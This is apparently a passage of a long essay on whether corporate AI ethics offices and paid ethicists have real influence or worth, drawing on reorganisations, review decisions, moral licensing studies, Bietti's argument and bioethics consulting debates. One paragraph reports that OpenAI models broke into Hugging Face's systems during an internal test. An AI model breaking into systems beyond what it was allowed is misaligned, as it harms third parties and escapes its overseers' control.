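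Microsoft is the hardest case for Frimpong's argument. He found less visible conflict there than at Google or OpenAI, but concluded that even well-developed oversight is exposed to the same pressures. That may be true, but if open conflict counts as a sign of suppression, its absence should be slight evidence against suppression. Staff at Microsoft may instead have stopped objecting, and public documents can't show whether objections succeed quietly or nobody bothers to make them. Frimpong acknowledges that he had no interviews or internal records and coded all the material alone, and his stated aim is to develop a theory. His account is useful as a theory because it describes how an office that once had influence could become symbolic without anybody deciding that it should.

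### Teams that companies have closed or moved

News reports from 2026 contain plenty of the kind of evidence Frimpong used. In February, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly and warned of risks (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). By August, Chloé Bakalar had left her post as OpenAI's head of ethics after less than a year (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026).

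Meanwhile, Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind into its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). This brings the team closer to the staff who handle lobbying and public policy. Some people at Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. If Ali and her colleagues are right about reorganisations, it may also lose some of the contacts through which it heard about those models.

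OpenAI's case is less clear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in late July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders in these areas all report to its head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI largely agree on who does the work but disagree over whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

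A company might close its ethics team because the team never achieved anything or because it had begun to get in the way, and these reasons imply opposite things about the team's past influence. It might also spread the specialists among product teams so that they hear about plans sooner. A closure therefore doesn't prove that the company has stopped listening to its ethics staff. Departures are ambiguous too, because a person who resigns in protest has usually lost an argument, but most people who leave a job do so for other reasons, and it is rarely clear from a headline why someone left. It would be more useful to know whether anyone in the new arrangement can delay a launch.

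### Decisions that internal review changed

Someone at OpenAI evidently had the authority to pause work on a model. In early August 2026 the company paused some internal work on a coming model called Astra after finding that it was much better at cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On 18 August the company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

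Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. IBM had lost little by giving up facial recognition, but OpenAI was holding back the kind of model its whole business depends on. The first pause came about a week after the company, according to the Financial Times, broke up the team responsible for assessing such risks. The company's rules still had some effect on its decisions, whatever happened to the team.

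Outside events may explain part of this. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) links the pause to that attack, and OpenAI gives both the attack and the Astra results as reasons. The attack would have forced the company to secure its test environments whatever its own evaluators advised. But the attack alone does not explain why OpenAI first paused work on Astra in particular, so the internal tests probably mattered as well. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI also delayed Astra's wider release, which is a smaller step than refusing to release it.

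Google's refusal in 2020 to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to is a better candidate for a decision that came from inside the company. The public knew nothing about the deal until Reuters described it a year later, so no campaign against it can have influenced the ethics committee. The general climate may have influenced it. In late 2019, New York's financial regulator had opened an investigation into complaints that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men. Google's lawyers could have known about the investigation and might have given the same advice as the committee. Still, the committee reached its decision before the project had caused any harm or scandal.

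Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition owed more to outsiders. In June 2022 the company announced it would retire software intended to infer people's emotions from their faces. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that experts inside and outside Microsoft had raised privacy concerns and noted the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, had called in 2019 for a ban on using the technology in important decisions, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act included rules on it.

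However, no law yet required Microsoft to act, and the company made the change while applying a new internal standard for responsible AI. Outside critics seem to have supplied most of the argument, and the internal review gave the company a procedure for acting on it. Microsoft also made an exception for an app that describes the world to blind people. People who know the products ought to be good at noticing such uses, which a blunt campaign might easily have missed.

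Employees without ethics posts can also change a company's decisions. Green and colleagues recount that in 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage, in a project that could have led to billions of dollars in further contracts. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Unlike the engineers in the Manchester interviews, these employees had the advantage of acting together and under press scrutiny. How much each factor contributed is unclear, but neither is part of an ordinary ethics review.

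### Codes of ethics and moral licensing

An experiment, unlike a case history, can show what would have happened without the ethics work. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics changes what software engineers say they would do. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that each called for an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional body, and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

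This result is discouraging for companies that publish principles and expect engineers to absorb them. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If 168 people are split evenly into two groups and answer a yes-or-no question, the difference between the groups has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points. An experiment this size would usually miss the effect of a code that changed the decisions of 5% of engineers, though such an effect might be worthwhile across a large company. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and a document is a poor substitute for a colleague who can ask awkward questions and follow up on them.

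A company's good works might even make its workers behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people online for a short job and told some of them that the employer gave money to charity. The share who shirked their main task was at least a fifth higher among those workers. Further versions of the experiment pointed to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. The workers had given nothing themselves, but they apparently took some credit for their employer's donations.

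The same thing could happen to Larkfield's product teams. They might feel that they already work for a responsible firm because it has an ethics office, and skip a check they would otherwise have made. If the office caught 20 problems a year and the teams let through 25 more, applicants would be worse off than with no office. But List and Momeni did not test this. Their workers were temporary, and the misconduct hurt the employer rather than the public. An ethics office also differs from a charitable donation because it might inspect engineers' work, and expecting an inspection gives them a reason to be more careful.

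Vlasceanu and Collins describe a related danger in their finding that companies hand ethics over to tools and checklists. An engineer who leaves a problem to the checklist assumes that someone else has dealt with it, rather than feeling entitled to behave badly. Stating clearly who is responsible for each check should help with that assumption, but would probably do little about a sense of entitlement.

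### Why the evidence is hard to read

Counting public reports of internal objections would not reliably show how often such objections succeed, because successes and failures become public in different ways. People who lose an argument sometimes resign and talk to a journalist. Those who win usually go back to work, and the company has little reason to announce that it nearly sold a discriminatory product.

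The size of the distortion can be large. Let *s* be the true share of objections that succeed, *p* the chance that a success becomes public and *q* the chance that a failure does. The share of successes among the public cases is then

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

Suppose Larkfield's ethics staff make 40 serious objections and managers accept 20 of them. If one success in ten and three failures in ten become public, outsiders see two successes and six failures, and conclude that the office wins a quarter of its arguments when it wins half. Now suppose the company publicises half its successes, and strict confidentiality agreements limit leaks to one failure in twenty. Outsiders then see ten successes and one failure, a success rate of 91%, though the office still wins only half its arguments. Without some idea of the publicity rates *p* and *q*, outsiders can learn almost nothing about the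 success rate *s* from the public record. The cases that companies' own ethics chiefs described to Reuters are no more representative than the resignations reported in newspapers.

Some of the most important cases would not appear in any count, because nobody makes an objection. A product manager may never write a proposal, knowing that the ethics office would refuse it, and the office has then succeeded. An engineer may never raise a concern, expecting managers to ignore it, and that is a failure. Neither case leaves a record, so both offices would look idle from outside.

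*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies have become more open about how they release models to the public, but outsiders know far less about how they decide to use new models internally. Some researchers suspect that companies may have hardly any formal process for those decisions. If so, ethics staff may have no meeting where they can object.

Even complete records would not show what a company would have done without its ethics staff, but a company could learn a good deal by introducing ethics review in stages. Larkfield might have its ethics office review the work of five of its ten product teams this year, chosen at random, and add the rest next year. An outside tester could then compare how the two groups' products treat applicants. Technology companies routinely run similar experiments on web page layouts. Ten teams would be too few to detect a small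 effect, but several companies could pool their results, provided they agreed beforehand to publish whatever they found.

A less ambitious step would be to require better records. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified. A regulator with those records could at least count the objections that managers rejected.

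## The argument that ethical inquiry loses its own worth inside a company

Suppose better records showed that Larkfield's ethics staff won most of their arguments with managers. Bietti would still have a complaint. Her second argument is about the worth of the inquiry itself, whatever comes of it, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Moral inquiry has a special worth when people do it largely out of commitment to moral principle, in pursuit of truth, justice or the well-being of society.
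2. People have this commitment only if they are able and willing to question what their employer requires.
3. Ethics staff and ethics boards are generally unable or unwilling to question what the company requires.
4. So ethics work inside companies generally lacks much of the special worth of moral inquiry.
5. So ethics work inside companies is generally wrong.

Premise 3 is a factual claim with exceptions. For example, Google's ethics committee rejected at least one project that the sales team wanted. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about value, but they don't specify what kind of value this is or how easily an inquiry loses it. Step 5 does not follow from 4, since plenty of harmless activities lack the worth of moral inquiry.

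Bietti describes this worth mainly from the standpoint of people who argue about technology. Philosophy lets them step back from a quarrel over, say, face recognition and find out exactly where they disagree, and it makes them give reasons. It can move them from procedural questions, such as who sits on an ethics board, to whether the board can restrain the company at all. It may also help opponents find some common ground.

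She mentions John Rawls's method of "reflective equilibrium", in which people test their general principles against their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seem less secure, until the two fit. This helps to explain why limits matter. If Larkfield's managers have decided to sell a product, the company's ethicists can't revise that judgement, so they have to adjust everything else to fit it, and any principle that condemns the product will seem too strict.

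### Motive and scope

Bietti remarks that moral argument loses some of its worth when people engage in it for money or to please an employer. Her concern is the scope of their inquiry, meaning the range of questions and conclusions they are free to pursue. She also considers their motives, but thinks it unhelpful to concentrate on them. Some people join ethics boards to raise their profile, while many others hope to do some good or want to see how the company works.

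The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. A Larkfield employee might care deeply about justice but have the job of making rejection letters kinder. A vain professor might mostly want a prize but be able to pursue an argument about hiring software to any conclusion. The employee's inquiry is worth more if worth depends on motives, but the professor's is worth more if it depends on scope.

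Scope is a more practical test than motive because outsiders can check a board's mandate but can't directly observe its members' motives. A strict test of motives would also condemn much university philosophy, because professors are partly motivated by promotion too.

Motives still matter to some extent, though. Bietti's criticism covers an ethicist who "voluntarily ignores" the larger questions as well as one whom the company prevents from asking them. Suppose two ethicists may raise anything they like, and neither ever asks whether the police should use face recognition. One is afraid of losing her job, and the other finds error rates more interesting. If only the frightened one's work has lost some of its worth, the reason must involve their motives for keeping quiet. Bietti could reply that fear of dismissal is a limit on scope, since a company can narrow an inquiry without a written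 rule if everyone remembers which questions ended careers. That seems right, but it doesn't cover an ethicist whom nobody has threatened but who is eager to please.

Most people who do ethics for a living have several motives, and Bietti asks only that commitment to principle be a substantial part of the mix. The size of that part probably matters less than what the other motives affect. A mathematician who takes up a problem for the prize money still has to prove the theorem, so the money affects only her choice of problem. In ethics, money can more easily affect the answer, because philosophers have no agreed procedure for checking a moral argument line by line, and a writer who wants a certain conclusion can usually find a respectable premise that leads to it.

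It therefore helps to ask what someone would do if their pay and the argument conflicted. Larkfield's philosopher may love her subject and her salary equally, and for years no one will be able to tell which matters more to her, until she comes across a good argument against ranking job applicants by machine at all.

In *From Metaphysics to Language Philosophy* (Partisan Review, 1997), the philosopher Susan Haack argued that because people have mixed motives and can deceive themselves about them, it matters whether their surroundings support honest work. She thought good surroundings rewarded care and thoroughness and let researchers check one another's work. She considered fear of offending influential people a bad sign. Haack's argument gives Bietti a better reason to concentrate on scope than the one Bietti offers, the proverb about the road to hell.

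Haack was describing universities, however, and she judged them inhospitable. Academics had to publish constantly to get a job or a raise, whether or not they had anything to say. But a university mostly rewards philosophers for publishing at all, whereas a company that sells face recognition has a stake in what its philosophers conclude about face recognition. This difference weakens any defense of corporate ethics on the grounds that philosophers work under pressure everywhere.

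### What a face recognition board may not ask

Bietti illustrates the point about scope with a face recognition system that identifies white people more accurately than black people. She thinks an ethics board would be right to demand a correction, but that it should also make sure nobody uses the system where it might do irreparable harm to black people. The board might have to consider keeping the system away from the police, or from society at large, and leaving the decisions to human beings.

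Some invented figures show how much the permitted question leaves out. Suppose the system wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 of the white people it scans and 5 in 1,000 of the black people. The police in one city scan white residents 10,000 times a year and black residents 40,000 times. The board then reduces the error rate for black people to 1 in 1,000.

| False matches a year | White residents | Black residents |
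|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 10 | 200 |
| After the correction | 10 | 40 |
| After the correction, if the police scan everyone five times as often | 50 | 200 |

The correction spares black residents 160 false matches a year, which is a real achievement. They still suffer four times as many as white residents, because the police scan them four times as often. If the police take the correction as permission to use the system more, black residents may face as many false matches as before. So the board can't properly answer even the question it is allowed to ask, whether the correction protects black residents, without considering how the police will use the system.

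Replacing the machine with human decisions might not be an improvement either, because police officers also misidentify faces. But a board could judge this only if it were free to compare the two.

The limits can also favour one moral theory over another. Bietti describes three objections to surveillance. It makes people censor themselves, so they develop less freely. It harms people, for example through discrimination. And it fails to treat them as equals, because it is covert and falls on some people more than others. Someone who cares mainly about harm may be satisfied with measures that reduce it, while someone who thinks surveillance is disrespectful may want a total or near-total ban. A board that can recommend only repairs can act on the objection from harm, but it can't recommend the ban that the objection from respect may require. Its mandate settles a dispute between moral views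 without anybody having argued for the result. A repair could even make self-censorship worse, since protesters have more to fear from a camera that never makes a mistake.

Limits like these don't always come from an employer. Linnet Taylor and Lina Dencik, whom Bietti quotes, studied the expert group that dropped its "red lines" from the European Commission's AI guidelines. After months of discussion, its corporate members had insisted that the phrase "red lines" not appear anywhere in the document, and that "non-negotiable" be removed too. Taylor and Dencik concluded that the group had lost an important part of the task of ethics. The members could still discuss which uses of AI were bad, but not conclude that any were bad enough to rule out.

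### Juries and commissions

Bietti does not make clear how much worth a limited inquiry loses. She says that inquiry for money loses "some" of its worth, but that a board confined to correcting the algorithm seems to "lack substantive independent value". She also says that philosophy achieves its full potential only with a "full and unrestricted" commitment to principle and justice.

If only unrestricted inquiry had any worth, hardly anyone's inquiry would have it. A jury decides whether the defendant did what the law forbids, not whether the law is good. A public commission on a train crash may have to find the cause without saying who should own the railways. Few people would call either body's deliberations worthless, and a jury that argues honestly for three days over a doubtful identification seems to be doing something admirable.

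But a jury's limits differ from those of a company's board. The jury's limits come from general rules that neither side wrote for the case. The jury leaves out whether the penalty for theft is wise, but the legislature can consider that question, and the jury doesn't need the answer to decide whether a man stole a car. The face recognition board isn't assured of any of these advantages. The company that profits from the system also wrote the board's mandate, and the board can't judge its own correction without knowing about police use.

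The company might reply that police use is a matter for the legislature too, and that it would be presumptuous for a handful of appointed experts to decide it for the whole country. This is a good argument against letting ethics boards make public policy. But the board would be deciding only whether its own company should sell to the police, and somebody at the company has to decide that anyway.

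The most reasonable view seems to be that limits reduce an inquiry's worth by degrees, and reduce it most when people can't answer the permitted question well without asking the forbidden one. On that view, a Larkfield tester's comparison of two formulas for measuring bias loses little worth if the tester can't discuss the company's business model. Much more is lost when managers ask an ethicist whether a product is fair to applicants but forbid questions about what employers do with the product's rankings.

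### Worth having for its own sake, on a condition

Suppose a professor and a company employee each wrote a paper on formulas for measuring bias, and the two papers were identical word for word. The employee's contract forbade her to criticise her company's products, but she had no wish to. If an inquiry's worth depended only on the inquiry itself, the two would be worth the same. Bietti says that philosophical thinking must have the *potential* to reach beyond a company's limits, which suggests that the employee's inquiry is worth less even though the limits never affected what she wrote. If so, its worth depends partly on something outside the inquiry.

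That would make it a final value of the kind Korsgaard (2012) defended in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983. She argued that the contrast between ends and means is separate from the contrast between value a thing has in itself and value it gets from elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake because of its part in their lives, and Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan (1998) argued in *Rethinking intrinsic value* that even a thing's usefulness might contribute to the value it has for its own sake.

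Moral inquiry is more like happiness, as Kant understood it, than like a pen or a pan. Langton (2007) explains in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that Kant thought people always want happiness for its own sake, but that it has value only when a good will accompanies it. On this view, a successful tyrant's contentment adds nothing good to the world. Bietti's first premise makes good sense if moral inquiry is similar, worth having for its own sake but only when the people doing it are free to follow the argument and try to do so.

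"Final value" may be the more exact name for this worth, but Bietti can probably go on calling it "intrinsic", since the label makes little difference to the argument. *Value Theory* (2014) describes both a strict view of intrinsic goodness and a looser one, on which a thing's intrinsic goodness is whatever part of the world's goodness is located in it. On the looser view, that goodness may depend on anything. According to *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, Kagan was also inclined to reject the proposal that philosophers reserve the word for the strict sense.

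Langton describes another way of valuing something, which Korsgaard had left out. A man called Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, neither as a means to something else nor purely for its own sake. People might value moral inquiry for the sake of justice in the same way, as a form of caring about justice that would matter even if it never brought any about. Ethics work done only to satisfy a company would then lack this kind of value even if it was done well, much as a ring from a marriage of convenience would lack it even if the gold was good.

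There is still a tension in Bietti's account of aims. She holds that moral inquiry loses value the more people do it for the sake of outcomes independent of the process, but she also wants them to do it in pursuit of justice, and a just society is such an outcome. A campaigner who takes up moral philosophy to get a surveillance law passed is using it as a means, much as a publicist would, and may be just as tempted to skip an awkward argument.

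One way out is to distinguish finding out what justice requires from bringing it about. Finding out is part of moral inquiry, so someone with that aim isn't using the inquiry for an outside purpose. Bringing justice about is worthwhile, but a person can do it without inquiring into anything. Bietti leans towards the first aim in the abstract of her first version, where she says philosophy has intrinsic value as a way of seeking knowledge. If she adopted that aim throughout, she would have to accept that a genuine inquiry can reach a conclusion that suits the company, and give up some of her hope that inquiry, properly done, is emancipatory by nature.

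### Who loses when the worth is missing

Bietti says moral inquiry is valuable as a process "particularly for those engaging in it". She also says its moral value *for society* weakens as people use it for other ends. Which kind of value she means makes a considerable difference.

If ethical inquiry has worth because it is good for the inquirer, then she is the one who loses when a company restricts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between what is good for a person and what is good, period. A villain's health is good for him, but it may not be a good thing that he has it. Free inquiry may likewise be good for a company's philosopher, so that restricting it deprives her of something. But she took the job, perhaps knowing the restrictions, and she is paid for it. Her intellectual frustration does not make the applicant whom Larkfield's software turns down any worse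 off.

If free inquiry is simply good, rather than good for particular people, then a company that restricts it leaves the world with a little less of something good. That may be a pity, but no particular person has grounds for complaint.

If the worth of ethical inquiry belongs to society, then losing it harms people, but the argument risks becoming Bietti's first argument, about the effects of corporate ethics work. At least one effect on society depends especially on the scope a reviewer is given. People learn from her silence on an issue, and they learn less if she wasn't free to raise it.

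Suppose that 40% of a company's products have a serious moral flaw, and that a reviewer who is free to report anything finds and reports 80% of the flaws, with no false alarms. If she reports nothing about a product, the chance that it is flawed falls from 40% to about 12%. Now suppose that she works just as hard and writes only what is true, but her contract forbids her to mention half of the flaws she finds. If she reports nothing, the chance falls only to about 29%. A customer who assumes that she was free to report everything will trust the product far too much.

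This is a real loss to the public, but the company could largely repair it by publishing a list of the questions the reviewer was not allowed to address. Customers would then know how little to infer from her silence. The limits on a jury do less of this harm partly because anyone can find out what they are.

### From a missing value to a wrong

Even if corporate ethics work lacks the worth of free inquiry, it isn't necessarily wrong to do it or pay for it. Advertising jingles lack the worth of symphonies, but it isn't wrong to write them. Lift inspection is narrow and repetitive and involves no moral inquiry, but it keeps people safe. Larkfield could say that its ethics review is meant to do the same kind of job.

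So Bietti also needs a premise about why it is wrong to do or commission moral inquiry that lacks its special worth. Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel and Haack each offer material for one, though none of them was writing about ethics washing.

#### Damage to a practice

MacIntyre's *After Virtue* uses "practice" for a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. *On the implications of the practice* explains the idea with his example of chess. People who try to play well gain "internal goods" that come only from the activity, and one player's excellence benefits everyone who cares about the game. Money, power and fame are "external goods". People can get them in many ways, and there are usually losers as well as winners.

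A practice also needs institutions, such as a chess club, and institutions must concern themselves with external goods. The club has to collect fees and protect its reputation. It may raise fees and recruit stronger players to climb the leagues, making the club worse for the ordinary members who came to enjoy the game and get better at it. MacIntyre thought that without justice, courage and truthfulness, practices could not resist "the corrupting power of institutions".

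*Exclusion and Legitimacy* (Kazakov, 2021) proposes that philosophy is a practice in this sense. If it is, MacIntyre's account suggests the premise that *it is wrong to damage a widely shared practice for money or status*. Companies might damage philosophy this way by rewarding agreeable work with high salaries and well-funded conferences. Younger philosophers would learn to write agreeably, and standards would fall even among those who never took a company's money. The people harmed would include everyone who relies on philosophers for honest criticism.

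But MacIntyre also insisted that no practice survives for long without institutions. Universities hand out money and status too, so it can't be wrong merely to do philosophy inside an organisation that pursues them. A critic would have to show that corporate posts have lowered the standards of moral philosophy, which is a much bigger claim than saying the posts are narrow.

*On the implications of the practice* also argues that business itself is a practice. It cites MacIntyre's description of a good fishing crew, whose members are devoted to fishing well and to playing their part. By analogy, making hiring software well might include treating applicants fairly, and an in-house ethicist could help the company excel at its own practice without debasing philosophy. MacIntyre would probably have been suspicious of this, since he thought employers organised much modern work in ways that excluded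 the features of a practice. *Practices Governance Politics* warns that applying his ideas to business ethics is likely to be more problematic than some of his allies assumed.

MacIntyre relies on the good character of the people in a practice to protect it from corruption, which is also awkward for Bietti. Whether a philosopher keeps her standards might then depend on her courage, even in a bad company or a good university. This brings back the question of motives, which Bietti wanted to set aside.

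#### Corruption by payment

In his lectures *What Money Can't Buy*, Sandel (1998) objects to markets partly because buying and selling can corrupt certain goods, meaning that people come to value them in a lower way than the goods deserve. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of his later book of the same name retells his best-known example. Some day care centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. Parents had previously felt obliged to be on time, but they treated the fine as a fee for extra care.

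A manager who pays for an ethics office might come to see moral objections in a similar way, as a cost of doing business that the company has already met. The missing premise would then be that *it is wrong to turn moral inquiry into something a company buys, because this degrades it.*

The review objects that Sandel never explains how to tell when market norms will displace other norms. The objection is serious here, because philosophers have long taken salaries, and this is not usually thought to spoil their philosophy. A salary and a bribe both pay a judge, but only the bribe corrupts, because it buys a verdict. A company that pays for a philosopher's time and leaves her conclusions alone does not obviously degrade anything. If it pays for her conclusions, the fault is in buying them, and appealing to the moral limits of markets adds little to the explanation.

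Debra Satz makes a related point about Sandel's argument in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*. If markets weaken people's willingness to act for one another's sake, society needs to keep some areas of life outside the market, but the argument doesn't establish which ones. Applied to ethics, this would be a reason to protect independent philosophy departments, but not a reason to forbid anyone to work for Google.

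Satz also suggests that fairness may matter more than corruption. A cash gift may be crude, but lobbyists who buy political influence affect everybody else. Companies that pay for much of the moral discussion of their own products might be open to the same criticism, since people with less money have less say over which questions get discussed. This would be wrong even if every philosopher they paid did excellent work, so it doesn't support Bietti's second argument, which requires that the work itself lack worth.

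#### Counterfeit inquiry

Haack's account of inquiry comes closest to what Bietti needs. Haack (2011), in *Epistemology*, describes genuine inquiry as an attempt to discover the truth of some question. A historian investigating whether Thomas Jefferson fathered the children of a woman he enslaved wants to reach whichever answer is true. Someone who has already chosen a conclusion and is looking for evidence to support it isn't really inquiring. Haack's example is an official inquiry that will reach a reassuring answer about a scandal whatever the evidence.

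In her essay in Partisan Review (1997), she divided such pseudo-inquiry into two kinds. A "sham reasoner" makes a case for something he already believes and won't give up. A "fake reasoner" makes a case for something whose truth he doesn't care about, in order to advance himself. A company might employ both a sham reasoner, such as an ethicist who argues from the certainty that its products make the world better, and a fake reasoner, such as one who would defend any product for a promotion.

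Haack also explains how pseudo-inquiry hurts other people. An honest inquirer who gets something wrong leaves the evidence in plain view, so others can correct her. Sham and fake reasoners play down unwelcome evidence and hide weak arguments behind obscure language, which makes everyone else's work harder. In an earlier essay, Haack (1995) cited a prediction by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce: if sham reasoning became commonplace, people would come to regard reasoning as "mainly decorative" and would lose their grip on the idea of truth. The premise this suggests is that *it is wrong to pass off as inquiry something whose conclusion is fixed.*

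This premise does connect a missing worth with a wrong, but it covers less than Bietti wants. A company can limit what a board asks without fixing the answer. The board that may ask only about error rates doesn't know in advance what they are, and if it honestly tries to find out, its inquiry is genuine by Haack's definition. Haack's argument therefore would not count against the board's work, although Bietti's argument from scope would.

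Haack also distinguishes inquiry from its imitations by the inquirer's motive, which Bietti thought it unhelpful to discuss. Bietti can adapt the idea, because an inquiry can be a sham even when everyone who carries it out is sincere. Suppose Larkfield asks five honest consultants, working separately, whether a doubtful product is acceptable, and each has a 30% chance of concluding that it is. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If Larkfield always publishes an approving report and withholds the others, it has largely fixed the answer without asking anyone to be dishonest. The sham lies in how the company set up and used the work, and an outsider with access to the records could establish it without knowing the consultants' motives.

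Arguing for a fixed conclusion isn't wrong in itself. Defence lawyers do it openly and mislead nobody, because everyone knows it is their job. A company could employ a philosopher as its advocate on the same terms. A company does wrong when it presents advocacy as an open investigation, or presents an investigation of one question as if it had settled another. An ethics board reviewing a face recognition system misleads nobody if it reports that it compared error rates and had no authority to consider police use, even if the report is worth little as moral philosophy. If the company then tells a city council that the board has approved the system for the police, it misleads the council.

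## Ethicists on a company's payroll

A philosopher offered a job at a technology company has to guess how free she will be there. Bioethicists, who work on moral questions in medicine, have faced the same choice since the 1990s, when drug and biotechnology companies began asking them for advice. By 2001 they were arguing in print about whether to take companies' money.

### Bioethicists and drug companies

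The best-known case against ethicists taking company money is *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (Elliott, 2001), by a philosopher at the University of Minnesota. It describes how the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, lost a corporate gift. In 2000 the center's journal ran a special issue on Prozac in which several contributors, including Elliott, worried about how widely doctors were prescribing antidepressants, especially to people who were not clinically depressed. Eli Lilly, which made Prozac, then withdrew its yearly gift of $25,000, the center's largest from any company, and named the special issue as the reason.

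The editors had published without regard to Lilly's reaction, so some bioethicists concluded that Lilly's funding had not compromised anyone. Others thought that funders will eventually win if scholars have to choose between their work and their funders often enough. This second view needs a further assumption, either that each lapse makes the next one easier or that institutions gradually replace people who annoy donors with people who don't. If editors stand firm in 95% of such disputes, they have only about a 36% chance of standing firm in twenty in a row, but without either assumption, one lapse in twenty is hardly a victory for the funders.

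Thomas Donaldson of the Wharton School had compared ethics consultants to the accountants who audit a company's books. The client pays them, but they need a reputation for integrity, and this keeps them honest. Elliott replied that an outsider can recheck the books and catch a crooked auditor, whereas nobody can reliably tell an ethicist who changed her mind for good reasons from one who changed it for money. (Within months the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, showed that reputation doesn't always keep accountants honest either.)

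Elliott also made an argument that holds even if money never sways anyone. A police officer who takes cash to overlook a speeding driver, and then writes the ticket anyway, has still taken a bribe. Nobody would let corporate litigators pay judges, however fair the judges were, because courts rely on the public's belief that judges have no stake in the result.

The comparison with judges fits only part of what ethicists do. A philosopher who privately tells Larkfield how to treat job applicants is more like the company's lawyer, who doesn't claim to be impartial. But Elliott pointed out that paid consultants also kept teaching, sitting on research review boards and appearing on television, roles in which people took them for independent experts. They rarely mentioned their clients unless required to, which was uncommon at the time. In 2002 the consumer group CSPI found that only two of 53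 bioethics journals had published requirements for disclosing conflicts of interest.

Disclosure would not solve a further problem, which Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, called cherry picking. Bioethicists disagree about a great deal and publish their opinions, so a company can pick a scholar who already holds a convenient view and ask for her honest opinion. She does nothing wrong and may never suspect why the company chose her. Rasmussen was unsure whether the company does anything wrong either, because forcing it to hire opponents as well might produce only endless disagreement. But if the company then announces that an independent expert agrees with it, the public learns almost nothing, because the company knew her view when it chose her.

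### The defence of paid advice

Elliott's critics thought he wanted a purity that no scholar has. Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics [and Other Fables]* remarked that drug company money given to medical schools paid for much of his own post, as it did for most bioethics posts in large medical centers. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who defended consulting, argued similarly in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves* that all money comes from somewhere and that ethicists have long accepted fees from hospitals.

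These replies show that Elliott can't object to all money that originally came from companies, but they don't show that all such money is alike. A company that employs a philosopher can quickly dismiss her, while a company that donates to her medical school can't easily do so and may not know her name. How directly the funder can punish a particular conclusion seems to matter more than where the money came from.

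Zoloth also noticed that the people who argued for working unpaid tended to have tenure. She doubted that refusing a fee would remove the temptation, because unpaid consultants enjoy access to powerful people and secret knowledge just as much as paid ones do.

Two American professional societies set up a task force to decide how bioethicists could consult for companies and remain independent. *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody et al., 2002) reported its conclusions. The task force started from the premise that companies' requests for ethical advice deserve encouragement, then described the risks to a consultant's independence and suggested ways to manage them. It did not call any arrangement unacceptable. Seven of its ten members had themselves consulted for drug or biotechnology companies, and the two societies did not endorse the conclusions. In the same issue of the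 journal, Stuart Youngner and Robert Arnold dismissed the report as a how-to manual for a guild that wanted to promote what it was already doing.

That was a little harsh, because people who have done the work know best where the pressure comes from. Arthur Caplan, who co-wrote the report, had resigned from the ethics board of Advanced Cell Technology, a biotechnology company. According to Christianity Today (2001), he complained that the company was using his name without seeking his advice. But a list of ways to manage risk is of limited use if it leaves out when a consultant should quit.

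Zoloth thought a consultant should disclose who her clients are and how she advised them, work with colleagues instead of alone, and regard herself as responsible to society. A technology company's philosopher can easily disclose her client, since everybody knows who employs her. The rest is harder, because her colleagues work for the same company and she has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. Zoloth thought such agreements were not so different from a doctor's duty to keep a patient's secrets. But that duty protects the patient, who is the weaker party, while the agreement protects the philosopher's employer.

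In 2008 Mark Frankel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science published a survey of 21 ethicists who advised biotechnology companies. On average they rated their usefulness at 8 out of 10, but a third did not know whether or how the company had used their advice. The sample was tiny, but the results suggest that an ethicist's sense of being useful is a poor guide to whether she should stay.

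### Whether funding changes conclusions

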